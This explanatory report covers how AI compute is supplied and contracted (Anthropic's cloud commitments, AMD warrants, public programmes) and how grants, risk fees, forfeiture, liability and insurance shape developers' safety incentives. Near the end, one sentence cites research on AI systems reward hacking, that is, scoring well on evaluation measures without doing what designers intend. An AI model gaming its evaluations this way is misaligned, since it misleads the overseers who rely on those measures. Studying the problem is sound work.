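# How compute is allocated to AI labs and national programmes, and how funding rules affect safety incentives

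## What compute is, who controls it and how it is handed out

Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI systems. In practice it means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Suppliers and public programmes often measure it in GPU hours. One GPU hour is the use of one graphics processor for one hour.

Developers (the companies and public teams that build general-purpose AI models) can rent compute from cloud companies, build their own data centres, apply to governments for compute, or receive it from investors as part of a larger deal. Every route comes with terms, such as a price, a time limit, a required test score or a share of the company. These terms affect how much a developer gains from each use of its chips, so they can raise or lower safety effort, which is the compute, staff and time a developer spends on making its systems less likely to cause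 harm.

### Why compute is easier to ration than talent or ideas

An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute, and skilled people to put them together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compared these inputs on whether an outsider can detect them, whether an owner can keep others from using them, whether anyone can measure them, and how few suppliers there are. Only compute rated high on all four. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in a large building that uses a lot of power. An inspector can count the chips and look up their speed and memory.

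A chip has a finite capacity, and developers can't use the same capacity at the same time, so whoever holds the chip can grant or refuse access. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the copy takes nothing away from the first user. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Talent is hard to measure, since citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can direct people's work.

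Chip counts are an incomplete measure of capability, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same hardware. A grant of 10,000 GPU hours therefore yields more capability in later years than in earlier ones. Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute. A chip count also does not show what the chips are being used for, which matters a great deal to a funder who wants to pay for safety.

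### Three uses that compete for the same chips

AI developers use compute mainly for inference, capability research and safety research. Inference means running finished models for customers, for example to answer questions or write code. Capability research includes training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) lists three kinds of safety research: alignment, which tries to give models the goals their developers intended; interpretability, which studies models' inner workings; and testing.

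Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article on the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, or about 27%. Most of the rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The company runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. It reports that customers want more than it can supply.

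Figures for safety are much rougher. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, based on best-effort labels for a single week. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four years. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These percentages are not comparable, because the first is a share of research compute in one week, the second a share of the compute secured by 2023, and the third a share of a budget.

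Extra safety compute has to come from serving customers or from capability research, and Gan models the choice between them. The model starts with 50% of compute going to capability research, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety. Taking more from customers reduces their current service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each stronger model arrives, but it also delays better models for customers and prolongs exposure to the risks of the models already running.

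In the baseline case, raising safety's share of compute to 14.8% by taking compute from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. The 75% is a judgment from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, so neither probability deserves much weight. The comparison between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research is more useful. In the baseline, once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, slowing it to fund safety sacrifices less than taking compute from customers, however much compute customers could use. In Anthropic's accounts for early 2026, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use, so research's true share could be below 64%.

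Any rule that reserves compute for safety also depends on identifying which work is safety research. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Some work is both, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer and also easier to sell.

### From chip maker to developer

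A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it chooses, within the limits of export law, which factories get them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses those machines to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. When its production lines are full, it decides which chip designers wait. Nvidia designs chips and decides which buyers to supply. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre GPU design above 90%, though their sources date from 2021 to 2023. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

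Companies that own data centres, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, decide which developers get capacity, at what price and for how long. Some also design chips, such as Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, which Anthropic uses to run its models alongside processors from Nvidia and AMD. The owner can also be a company better known for something else. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report, describes 2026 agreements that give Anthropic access to SpaceX's Nvidia processors for up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Nvidia chose to sell the processors to SpaceX, SpaceX chose to rent them to Anthropic, and Anthropic chooses what to run on them.

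Cloud companies are seldom neutral suppliers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Such a supplier has some reason to want its customer to do well, but also some reason to want its own AI division to do better.

Governments can step in at any point, but a control at one point can leave another open. US export rules forbid the direct sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, do not stop those companies from using such chips remotely, so they can still rent them. The last decision, how to divide the chips among customers, capability research and safety research, normally belongs to the developer alone. A funder can influence it only through the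 terms of support.

### The scale of private and public supply

Private spending is far larger than public spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 forecasts that the four largest spenders gave investors at the end of October: about $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in January's guidance. These sums cover all capital projects, though International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that most of the money is going to AI. Much of the resulting capacity never reaches the rental market, partly because Meta has no public cloud business.

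The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource is a set of public supercomputers for researchers and for small and medium-sized companies. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gives the commitment as an extra £1 billion to expand capacity twentyfold by 2030. The money is part of a plan that the government announced in January 2025. At about $1.30 to the pound, the four companies plan to spend over 500 times as much in calendar year 2026 alone as the UK has pledged for the whole period to 2030.

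Hardware counts show the same pattern. The two British machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, contain 6,472 AI processors between them. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 graphics processors to its customers in one recent quarter, according to International Business Times. The ratio is roughly 46 to 1, but it is only a crude guide because the chips differ in type and power.

Public programmes serve other users, though, and comparing totals can hide how much a small award helps them. The UK's route for small firms offers up to 20,000 GPU hours over three months, equivalent to running about nine processors continuously. That is too little to train a leading model but may be plenty for a start-up testing a product. The American counterpart, described in the OECD policy database under *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* (2026), has supported more than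 600 research projects and 6,000 students since it began as a pilot in 2024. It draws on 13 other federal agencies and 28 partners outside government, including technology companies, so part of the "public" supply comes from private firms.

The private total also depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, citing a Reuters analysis, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. If investors pull back, compute may become scarcer or more expensive for developers, and public support would then matter more than it does now.

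### Five forms of support

Support for compute takes five basic forms, which differ in what determines how much a developer receives. The examples below for the price subsidy and the performance-linked allocation are invented to show how they work.

| Form | What determines the amount | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grant | The funder sets it in advance, and results do not change it | The UK government offers a small firm up to 20,000 GPU hours for a three-month project. |
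| Price subsidy | The quantity of compute the developer buys | A ministry pays 40% of a start-up's cloud bill. |
| Performance-linked allocation | Measured results | A national team gets its second year of compute only if its model reaches a set score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. |
| Tax-linked funding | A tax base, such as chip sales or spending on safety | A government taxes AI chips and spends the revenue on safety research. |
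| Investment in return for a stake | A negotiated price for part of the company | Amazon and Google put money into Anthropic and gain if its value rises. |

Economists are discussing the chip tax, and Gan notes that Charles Jones raised it in a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Real arrangements often mix the forms. For example, a fixed-size grant is in effect performance-linked if everyone knows that the funder renews it only for teams with impressive results. Any of the five forms can also include a clawback, a rule that a recipient loses or repays support after breaking a condition or causing harm.

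### External harm and the safety tax

External harm is harm that a developer's choices cause to other people. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that helps someone design a new pathogen or a sophisticated computer virus. The damage could spread far from where the model ran, to people who never bought anything from the developer. Unless a court or regulator makes the developer pay, most of that cost never appears in its accounts.

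The cost of prevention does appear there. Researchers call it the safety tax, meaning the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safe. A developer incurs it by holding back a model for further testing, or by giving safety researchers chips that could have earned revenue. According to Gan, Anthropic stated in its filing that it has at times postponed a model's release, or offered it to fewer users at first, to give its safety measures time to catch up.

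Together these two ideas explain why a developer may spend less on safety than outsiders would want. Suppose a test costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which only $5 million would fall on the developer. Society gains from the test, but the developer loses $5 million by running it. A payment rule can close this gap between the developer's interests and society's if it rewards safety, or widen it if it rewards only speed and performance.

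Competition adds a separate pressure to move quickly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing for a commercial prize under a shared risk of catastrophe. Each gains from arriving earlier but considers only its own share of the danger added by its speed. The racing companies get through the riskiest period of development in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interests would extend it to 69 months. Most of the haste in the baseline comes from the contest for the prize, with less due to the external harm. This split partly results from Gan setting the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to put half their compute into capability research.

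Developers also have incentives to take safety seriously. A catastrophe would destroy the developer's own business too, and customers may avoid a supplier they distrust. A company's legal form can also encourage safety. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Competition may limit the effect of this duty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

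Gan's racing model gives some support to that caution, because one company's restraint achieves much less in the model than a rule that binds every company. The model also suggests that funding more safety work may not be enough while the race continues. Requiring every company to put 25% of its compute into safety, up from 5%, lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%, because it gives safety knowledge years longer to accumulate before the most capable systems arrive.

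## How a payment rule changes a developer's gain from safety

A payment changes which plan a developer chooses only if it is worth more under one plan than under another. Money that a developer receives regardless of what it does gives it no new reason to be careful. The terms of a programme can therefore matter more for safety than the amount of funding.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. A developer can follow a fast plan or a careful plan to win a prize worth 100, such as the profits from reaching a market first. The fast plan has a 50% chance of winning and a 10% risk of an accident. The careful plan has a 40% chance of winning and a 4% risk of an accident. An accident destroys the prize, costs the developer a further 20 and costs outsiders 500. Winning does not change the risk of an accident, and the developer cares only about its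 own average gain.

Under the fast plan, the developer has a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) of winning without an accident, so the prize of 100 is worth 45 on average. Subtracting the expected accident cost of 2 (10% of 20) leaves 43. Under the careful plan, the prize is worth 38.4 on average (0.4 × 0.96 × 100), and subtracting the expected accident cost of 0.8 (4% of 20) leaves 37.6. The developer chooses the fast plan because it is worth 5.4 more.

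Outsiders expect to lose 50 under the fast plan and 20 under the careful one. Subtracting their losses from the developer's gains gives a total of −7 for the fast plan and 17.6 for the careful plan. The careful plan is therefore better overall, and abandoning the project would be better than the fast plan.

The developer has some reason of its own to avoid accidents. If accidents cost it nothing and did not reduce the prize, the fast plan would lead by 10 (50 against 40). The developer's own losses from accidents reduce that lead to 5.4, which a payment rule has to offset.

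### Applying the rules

| Rule | Fast plan | Careful plan | Lead of the fast plan | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 43 | 37.6 | 5.4 | Fast |
| Fixed grant of 20 | 63 | 57.6 | 5.4 | Fast |
| Bonus of 30 for winning | 58 | 49.6 | 8.4 | Fast |
| 25% profit tax with full relief for losses | 32.25 | 28.2 | 4.05 | Fast |
| Fee of 100 times the accident probability | 33 | 33.6 | −0.6 | Careful |
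| Grant of 100, forfeited after an accident | 133 | 133.6 | −0.6 | Careful |

The fixed grant adds 20 to both plans, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The same logic applies in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models a company that supplies AI to competing businesses. A charge per token (a small unit of text used for billing) raises the businesses' cost of each extra sale, so they produce less. A flat subscription fee reduces their profit but doesn't change how much they produce.

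The bonus increases the fast plan's lead. The funder pays it before any accident shows, so it adds 15 to the fast plan and only 12 to the careful one. If the funder instead held the bonus until the danger had passed, and cancelled it after an accident, the lead would fall from 8.4 to about 7.4. That is still more than with no bonus, because the fast plan wins more often.

With full relief for losses, the profit tax takes a quarter of every gain and the government bears a quarter of every loss. Both plans shrink in the same proportion. The lead narrows, but no rate below 100% can reverse the order. (Taxes with weaker relief for losses affect risk-taking differently.)

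The fee works because it depends on the risk, costing the developer 10 under the fast plan and 4 under the careful one. Raising the fee rate by 1 cuts the fast plan's lead by 0.06, the difference between the two accident probabilities. The lead is 5.4 before the fee, so the developer is indifferent between the plans at a rate of 5.4 ÷ 0.06 = 90. A bonus for winning would raise this break-even rate to 140, so a government that also paid the bonus would need a much higher fee to get the same result.

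A rate of 100 is a fifth of the harm to outsiders, but it is enough here because the developer has just two plans, which are worth similar amounts to it. If the developer could choose among many levels of care, the rate would have to be the full 500 for it to give outsiders' losses the same weight as its own.

The fee also depends on an advance estimate of the accident probability. Suppose an assessor wrongly puts the careful plan's probability at 5% instead of 4%. With a rate of 100, the careful plan would then be worth 32.6 to the developer, who would go back to the fast plan, worth 33. With a rate of 500, the developer would still prefer the careful plan by a wide margin despite the same mistake.

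### A forfeited grant and a risk fee

A grant that the developer loses after an accident gives it the same incentive as a risk fee of the same size. If the grant is G and the accident probability is p, the developer keeps the grant with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is G × (1 − p), or G − Gp. This equals a fixed grant of G minus a risk fee of Gp. The fixed grant is the same under either plan, so only the fee affects the developer's choice, and the break-even size is again 90.

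The fee and the forfeitable grant differ in who pays. With a fee rate of 100, a developer on the careful plan pays 4. With a forfeitable grant of 100, the funder pays that developer 96 on average. Whichever plan it follows, the developer is better off by 100 under the grant than under the fee.

That transfer can affect whether a project happens. For example, a second developer's best plan might be careful but lose 5 on average. The developer would stay out of the market if it had to pay a fee, but a forfeitable grant of 100 would lead it to enter, adding a 4% risk of an accident that costs outsiders 500. A funder that wants only to make existing projects safer can therefore pay for additional risk.

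An assessor setting a fee has to judge the risk in advance, while a funder enforcing forfeiture only has to establish that an accident occurred and that the developer caused it, though this can be hard when the harm is diffuse. Forfeiture also exposes the developer to a small chance of a large loss, which will deter a cautious company more than a guaranteed fee equal to the average loss.

Forfeiture is useless if the developer has already spent the money and can't repay it. A funder can avoid this by holding back part of the grant, and the terms of a clawback determine how much it can recover. After the most extreme harms, there may be nobody left to collect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that no commercial insurer can cover an existential catastrophe. He suggests that the government could still charge developers in advance according to their risk. This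 would act as a tax on risk, meant to change behaviour because compensation would be impossible.

### Paying for what a funder can measure

The worked example gives the developer only two plans to choose from. A real developer divides its compute and staff among many tasks, and a funder can measure the results of some far better than others. A low accident risk is much harder to verify than a benchmark score or a release date, because an unsafe system may look the same as a safe one until something goes wrong.

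In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem for employers and workers. They showed that paying workers more for a measured task draws their effort away from an unmeasured one if the two compete for their attention. An employer should therefore pay less for measured results when it cannot measure the worker's other important tasks.

Their main example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the tests. Such plans can also encourage cheating. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher passing test answers to her pupils to improve her performance rating.

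In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees an imprecise score for one of them and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each point. The fixed sum only divides the gains between employer and worker, as the fixed grant did in the worked example. The rate directs effort. If task 1 is performance, which a funder can measure, and task 2 is safety, which it cannot, the best rate for performance is:

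α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the funder's gains from a little more performance and a little more safety. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on performance raises the cost of the next unit of safety effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more costly as the developer does more of it. The denominator reduces the rate if the score is noisy (σ²) and the developer dislikes risk (r).

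Suppose, with invented values, that the score is exact, so the formula's denominator is 1, and that B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are also 1. If the two tasks don't affect each other's costs, C₁₂ is zero and the best rate is 1. If they compete, with C₁₂ at 0.5, the best rate falls to 0.5. If safety is also worth three times as much to the funder as performance (B₂ = 3), the best rate falls to −0.5, so the funder should charge for performance instead of rewarding it. The formula assumes that the developer does some safety work unpaid, for instance because it cares about its reputation.

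Holmstrom and Milgrom also give conditions under which the best contract does not reward results. They consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure the builder's care over details, and a careless job is worthless. Any reward for speed would lead the builder to focus only on speed, so a fixed price works better, even if the builder does not mind risk. But this result holds only if the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and to divide his time as the owner asks.

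That last assumption fits AI developers poorly because the market already offers them a large reward for performance, like the prize of 100 in the example. A fixed grant leaves the incentive from that reward in place without adding to it.

In the same model, an employer can also restrict activities that compete with the unmeasured task, so a funder might forbid a team to sell its AI model during the grant period. Another option is to split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that, if two workers put in different amounts of effort, one should take the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest. A funder could pay the team that builds an AI model by results and give a separate safety team a fixed budget. This works only to the extent that the funder can separate the tasks.

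The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from other industries. Among electronics companies, the difficulty of measuring each salesperson's sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns fit the theory, but they are indirect evidence because they show which contracts companies chose, not how workers divided their effort.

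### When rewards for performance also reward safety

The result reverses if work on one task makes the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard definitions, under which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. C₁₂ is negative for complements. If C₁₂ is −0.5 and the other values are as before, the best rate for performance rises from 1 to 1.5, because the funder gets some extra safety with the performance it pays for.

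Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include this possibility in a model of companies that divide their compute between safety and performance. One number in the model sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. The safety tax is large when this number is high, and small or absent when it is near or below zero. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the tax may be small or absent when only safe systems succeed in the market, as with driverless cars, since few people would buy one that drove well but crashed often.

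Tsoy's model is similar in this respect. Extra safety training reduces errors without making the AI less useful, and the businesses that use the AI pay for this training because accidents cost them money. Competition among these businesses generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The AI's supplier may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

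These cases are weaker evidence for the harms in the worked example. Tsoy covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Customers notice such errors and can switch to a competitor, but they have much less reason to refuse a product that mainly endangers other people. Trout similarly distinguishes accidents that harm customers, where market pressure supports the law, from accidents that harm third parties, where it helps much less.

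A funder could also try to measure safety directly and pay for it. If the measure were exact, the funder could get whatever level of safety it wanted. An incomplete test gives the developer a reason to improve the behaviour it covers and neglect other safety work. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI systems themselves, which can score well on the measures used to judge them without doing what their designers want.

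### When a developer cannot pay for the harm it causes

The most direct way to change the developer's choice would be to make it compensate outsiders in full. In the example, the developer would then be left with −7 under the fast plan and 17.6 under the careful one, which are also the totals for everyone combined. It would therefore choose the careful plan without any grant or fee.

This works only if the developer can pay 500. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a party ignores any liability beyond its assets. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 debt the same as one that creates a $30,000 debt, because he loses everything in both cases. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof.

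Suppose the developer in the example can pay outsiders at most 60. Liability then costs it 6 on average under the fast plan and 2.4 under the careful plan, leaving 37 and 35.2 respectively, so it chooses the fast plan. The two plans would be equally attractive if it could pay 90. The fee and the forfeited grant have the same break-even amount, because under each rule the developer's expected loss is proportional to the accident risk.

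Limited assets also affect whether a risky project goes ahead. Shavell describes an electricity company with assets of $100 million that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it cannot lose more than it has. Similarly, the developer that can pay only 60 expects to gain 37 from a fast plan that is worth −7 to everyone together.

The break-even also depends on the legal standard. Strict liability makes a party pay for any accident it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care. If a court treated the careful plan as proper care, a developer on that plan would owe nothing, but one on the fast plan would still face a 10% chance of losing whatever it could pay. The break-even would then fall from 90 to 54. Shavell finds the same general pattern, but the result depends on the court being able to tell which plan the developer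 followed.

Compulsory insurance can help as well. A fair premium for 500 of cover would be 50 under the fast plan and 20 under the careful one, so it would act as a fee on the full external harm. The developer would also pay it up front, while it still has the money. But this only works if the insurer can observe how careful the developer is. If every developer pays the same premium, the fast plan again leads by 5.4. In Shavell's model, fully insured parties take no care if their insurers can't observe it.

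Few judgment-proof developers would buy such insurance voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses that he would otherwise leave to his victims. Shavell (2005) returns to another remedy, requiring parties to hold a minimum amount of assets. This would keep out those that could not pay for the harm they might cause, but his 1986 paper notes that it would also exclude a small company able and willing to pay the expected cost of its accidents.

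How much the problem affects an AI company depends on its size. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, asked which developers could pay a claim of $20 billion, roughly the largest sum that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He found it very implausible that the claim would bankrupt Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, but plausible that it would bankrupt many start-ups, although OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise more money from investors. His figures for these companies date from mid-2025 and are a poor guide to Anthropic's present position. He put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion, and it spent more than four times that on compute alone in the first half of 2026.

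The problem can arise with much smaller claims. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to AI legal services, which often come from young companies with limited funds. Their contracts also frequently limit their liability, so a customer may recover little even from a company that has money.

Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem for the leading developers. A company stands to lose its future profits, and its leaders may have other motives, but Shavell's model assumes that it cares only about the money it has now. Trout does not expect that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if each company had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for market share and to founders' overconfidence. This is a judgement rather than a finding, and he acknowledges strong evidence from environmental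 law that companies with few assets take less care.

Limited assets can also make safety spending cheaper for the company. Its victims could otherwise have claimed the money it spends on prevention, so they bear part of the cost. This could even lead a poor company to spend too much on care. Shavell points out that the effect is weaker for rarer accidents, which makes it a weak safeguard against catastrophes.

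### How a fixed grant can still matter

The fixed grant had no effect in the worked example because the developer could already afford both plans. Suppose it could also choose a third plan and spend 4 in advance on extra testing, which would keep its chance of winning at 0.5 and cut the accident risk to 4%. This plan is worth 43.2 after the cost of testing, slightly more than the fast plan's 43. A developer with cash would choose it without support, but one that has no cash and cannot borrow would have to take the fast plan. A grant of 20 would let that developer choose the third plan.

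The grant helps only if testing is the developer's best use of the money. If the same 4 could instead buy training that raised the chance of winning to 0.56, with the risk still at 10%, that option would be worth 44.4, and the developer would spend the grant on that training.

A shortage of time has much the same effect. A start-up that will run out of money in six months has to release a product before then, whether or not testing has finished. A grant that pays its staff for another three months allows a longer test. Computing time that expires on a set date is less helpful than cash. Competition can also create a shortage of time, and Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount on compute for one developer can put it far enough ahead to concentrate on safety.

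A fixed grant can also change the choice by giving the developer more to lose. Shavell finds that, under strict liability, parties with very few assets take no care, and that above a certain point care rises with assets. Suppose the developer is liable for all the harm it causes but can pay outsiders only 80. The fast plan is worth 35 to it and the careful plan 34.4, so it chooses the fast one. A fixed grant of 20, kept as cash, raises the amount it can pay to 100. The fast plan is then worth 53 and the careful plan 53.6, so it chooses the careful one.

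This requires the grant to be in the bank when the accident happens, because computing time the developer has already used adds nothing to what it can pay. A forfeiture clause would not strengthen the incentive in this case, because the developer would lose the 20 to its victims anyway. The clause would only send the money to the funder instead of the victims.

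## How private AI companies obtain compute, and what they owe in return

Large private compute contracts often require the developer to pay the same amount whatever it does. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027.

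Several lower totals have also been published, including the $518 billion that Reuters reported in September from a confidential draft. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating such totals as interchangeable, because some include spending that Anthropic may never have to make. Anthropic's contracts are unusually well documented because the company is selling shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so much of what outsiders know about its compute contracts comes from its suppliers.

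### Cloud purchase commitments

Under a purchase commitment, a developer promises to spend a minimum amount with a cloud company over several years. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach.

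Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists similar minimums of $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), the Reuters report carried by CNA, states that about 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

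Other suppliers give Anthropic more flexible terms. Nscale, a smaller cloud company, bills Anthropic only for capacity it has already delivered. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). The companies later enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts the full monthly fee at about $3.1 billion, starting in December 2026.

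The right to give notice begins when the initial periods end, in January and March 2027. After that, leaving would cost Anthropic about three months' fees, or $9.3 billion. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates what Anthropic must pay.

### Investment and computing credit

A supplier can also buy shares in a developer and pay partly with credit for its own services. The developer then gets compute without spending cash, in exchange for part of the company. Credit is less useful to the developer than cash because it cannot pay salaries or buy chips from a competitor. It also costs the supplier less than its face value if the supplier's normal prices include a profit.

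A cash investment combined with a purchase commitment works in a similar way. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic in $5 billion instalments, each released when Anthropic reaches a specified amount of computing capacity. Anthropic therefore gets the money sooner if it expands faster. Hindustan Times reports that Google has committed a further $20 billion, subject to performance targets. Anthropic pays both companies for cloud services, so some of the money returns to them. Critics call these arrangements circular deals.

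The investment does not give Amazon formal control. Mint reports that the contract caps Amazon's stake at 12% and that Amazon has no votes or board seat. Amazon's influence comes mainly from the computing capacity it supplies and the conditions attached to its investment.

### Shares that depend on chip purchases

In October 2025 the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which lets it buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025). OpenAI earns the right to buy the first batch once AMD has delivered enough chips to draw one gigawatt of power. To earn the rest, OpenAI and its partners must buy six gigawatts of chips in total, AMD's share price must reach a series of targets ending at $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions that AMD has not published.

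At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for it. The two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes, and it works much like one. The more chips OpenAI buys, the more of their cost it can recover in AMD shares. OpenAI loses any shares it has not earned by October 5, 2030.

OpenAI is committed to buying only the first gigawatt. It can decline the other five, but would lose part of the warrant. Deliveries have since begun to increase, and in the third quarter of 2026 AMD recorded a $1.07 billion charge for its warrants to OpenAI and Meta. Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge* (2026) reports that AMD expects to give more guidance in 2027 on when the two customers could meet the warrants' conditions.

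In AMD's deal with Anthropic, the supplier instead buys shares in the AI company. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply computing capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion.

A letter of intent is much weaker than either deal. In September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Ten weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement, Fortune (2025) reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026) quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the $100 billion was "never a commitment". Two days later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Nears Deal to Invest $20 Billion in OpenAI Round* (2026) described a $20 billion investment that was not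 yet final.

### Leases backed by debt

Anthropic is also leasing chips directly, partly to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. Its leases of Google-designed chips through Broadcom, which produces them, come to about $161.2 billion before interest. Neither side can cancel the leases except after a default.

Borrowed money pays for many of these chips. Lenders finance a company set up to buy the chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the rent repays the loans. The first such deal raised $35 billion. A second, worth $63 billion, followed on October 26, 2026, with deliveries expected from 2027.

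Broadcom protects the lenders if Anthropic stops paying. Under the second deal, Broadcom would cover the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the sale price of the equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which summarises a Fortune report. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom's loss could reach about $43 billion.

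Anthropic can also cover some of its quarterly rent payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic does not meet certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

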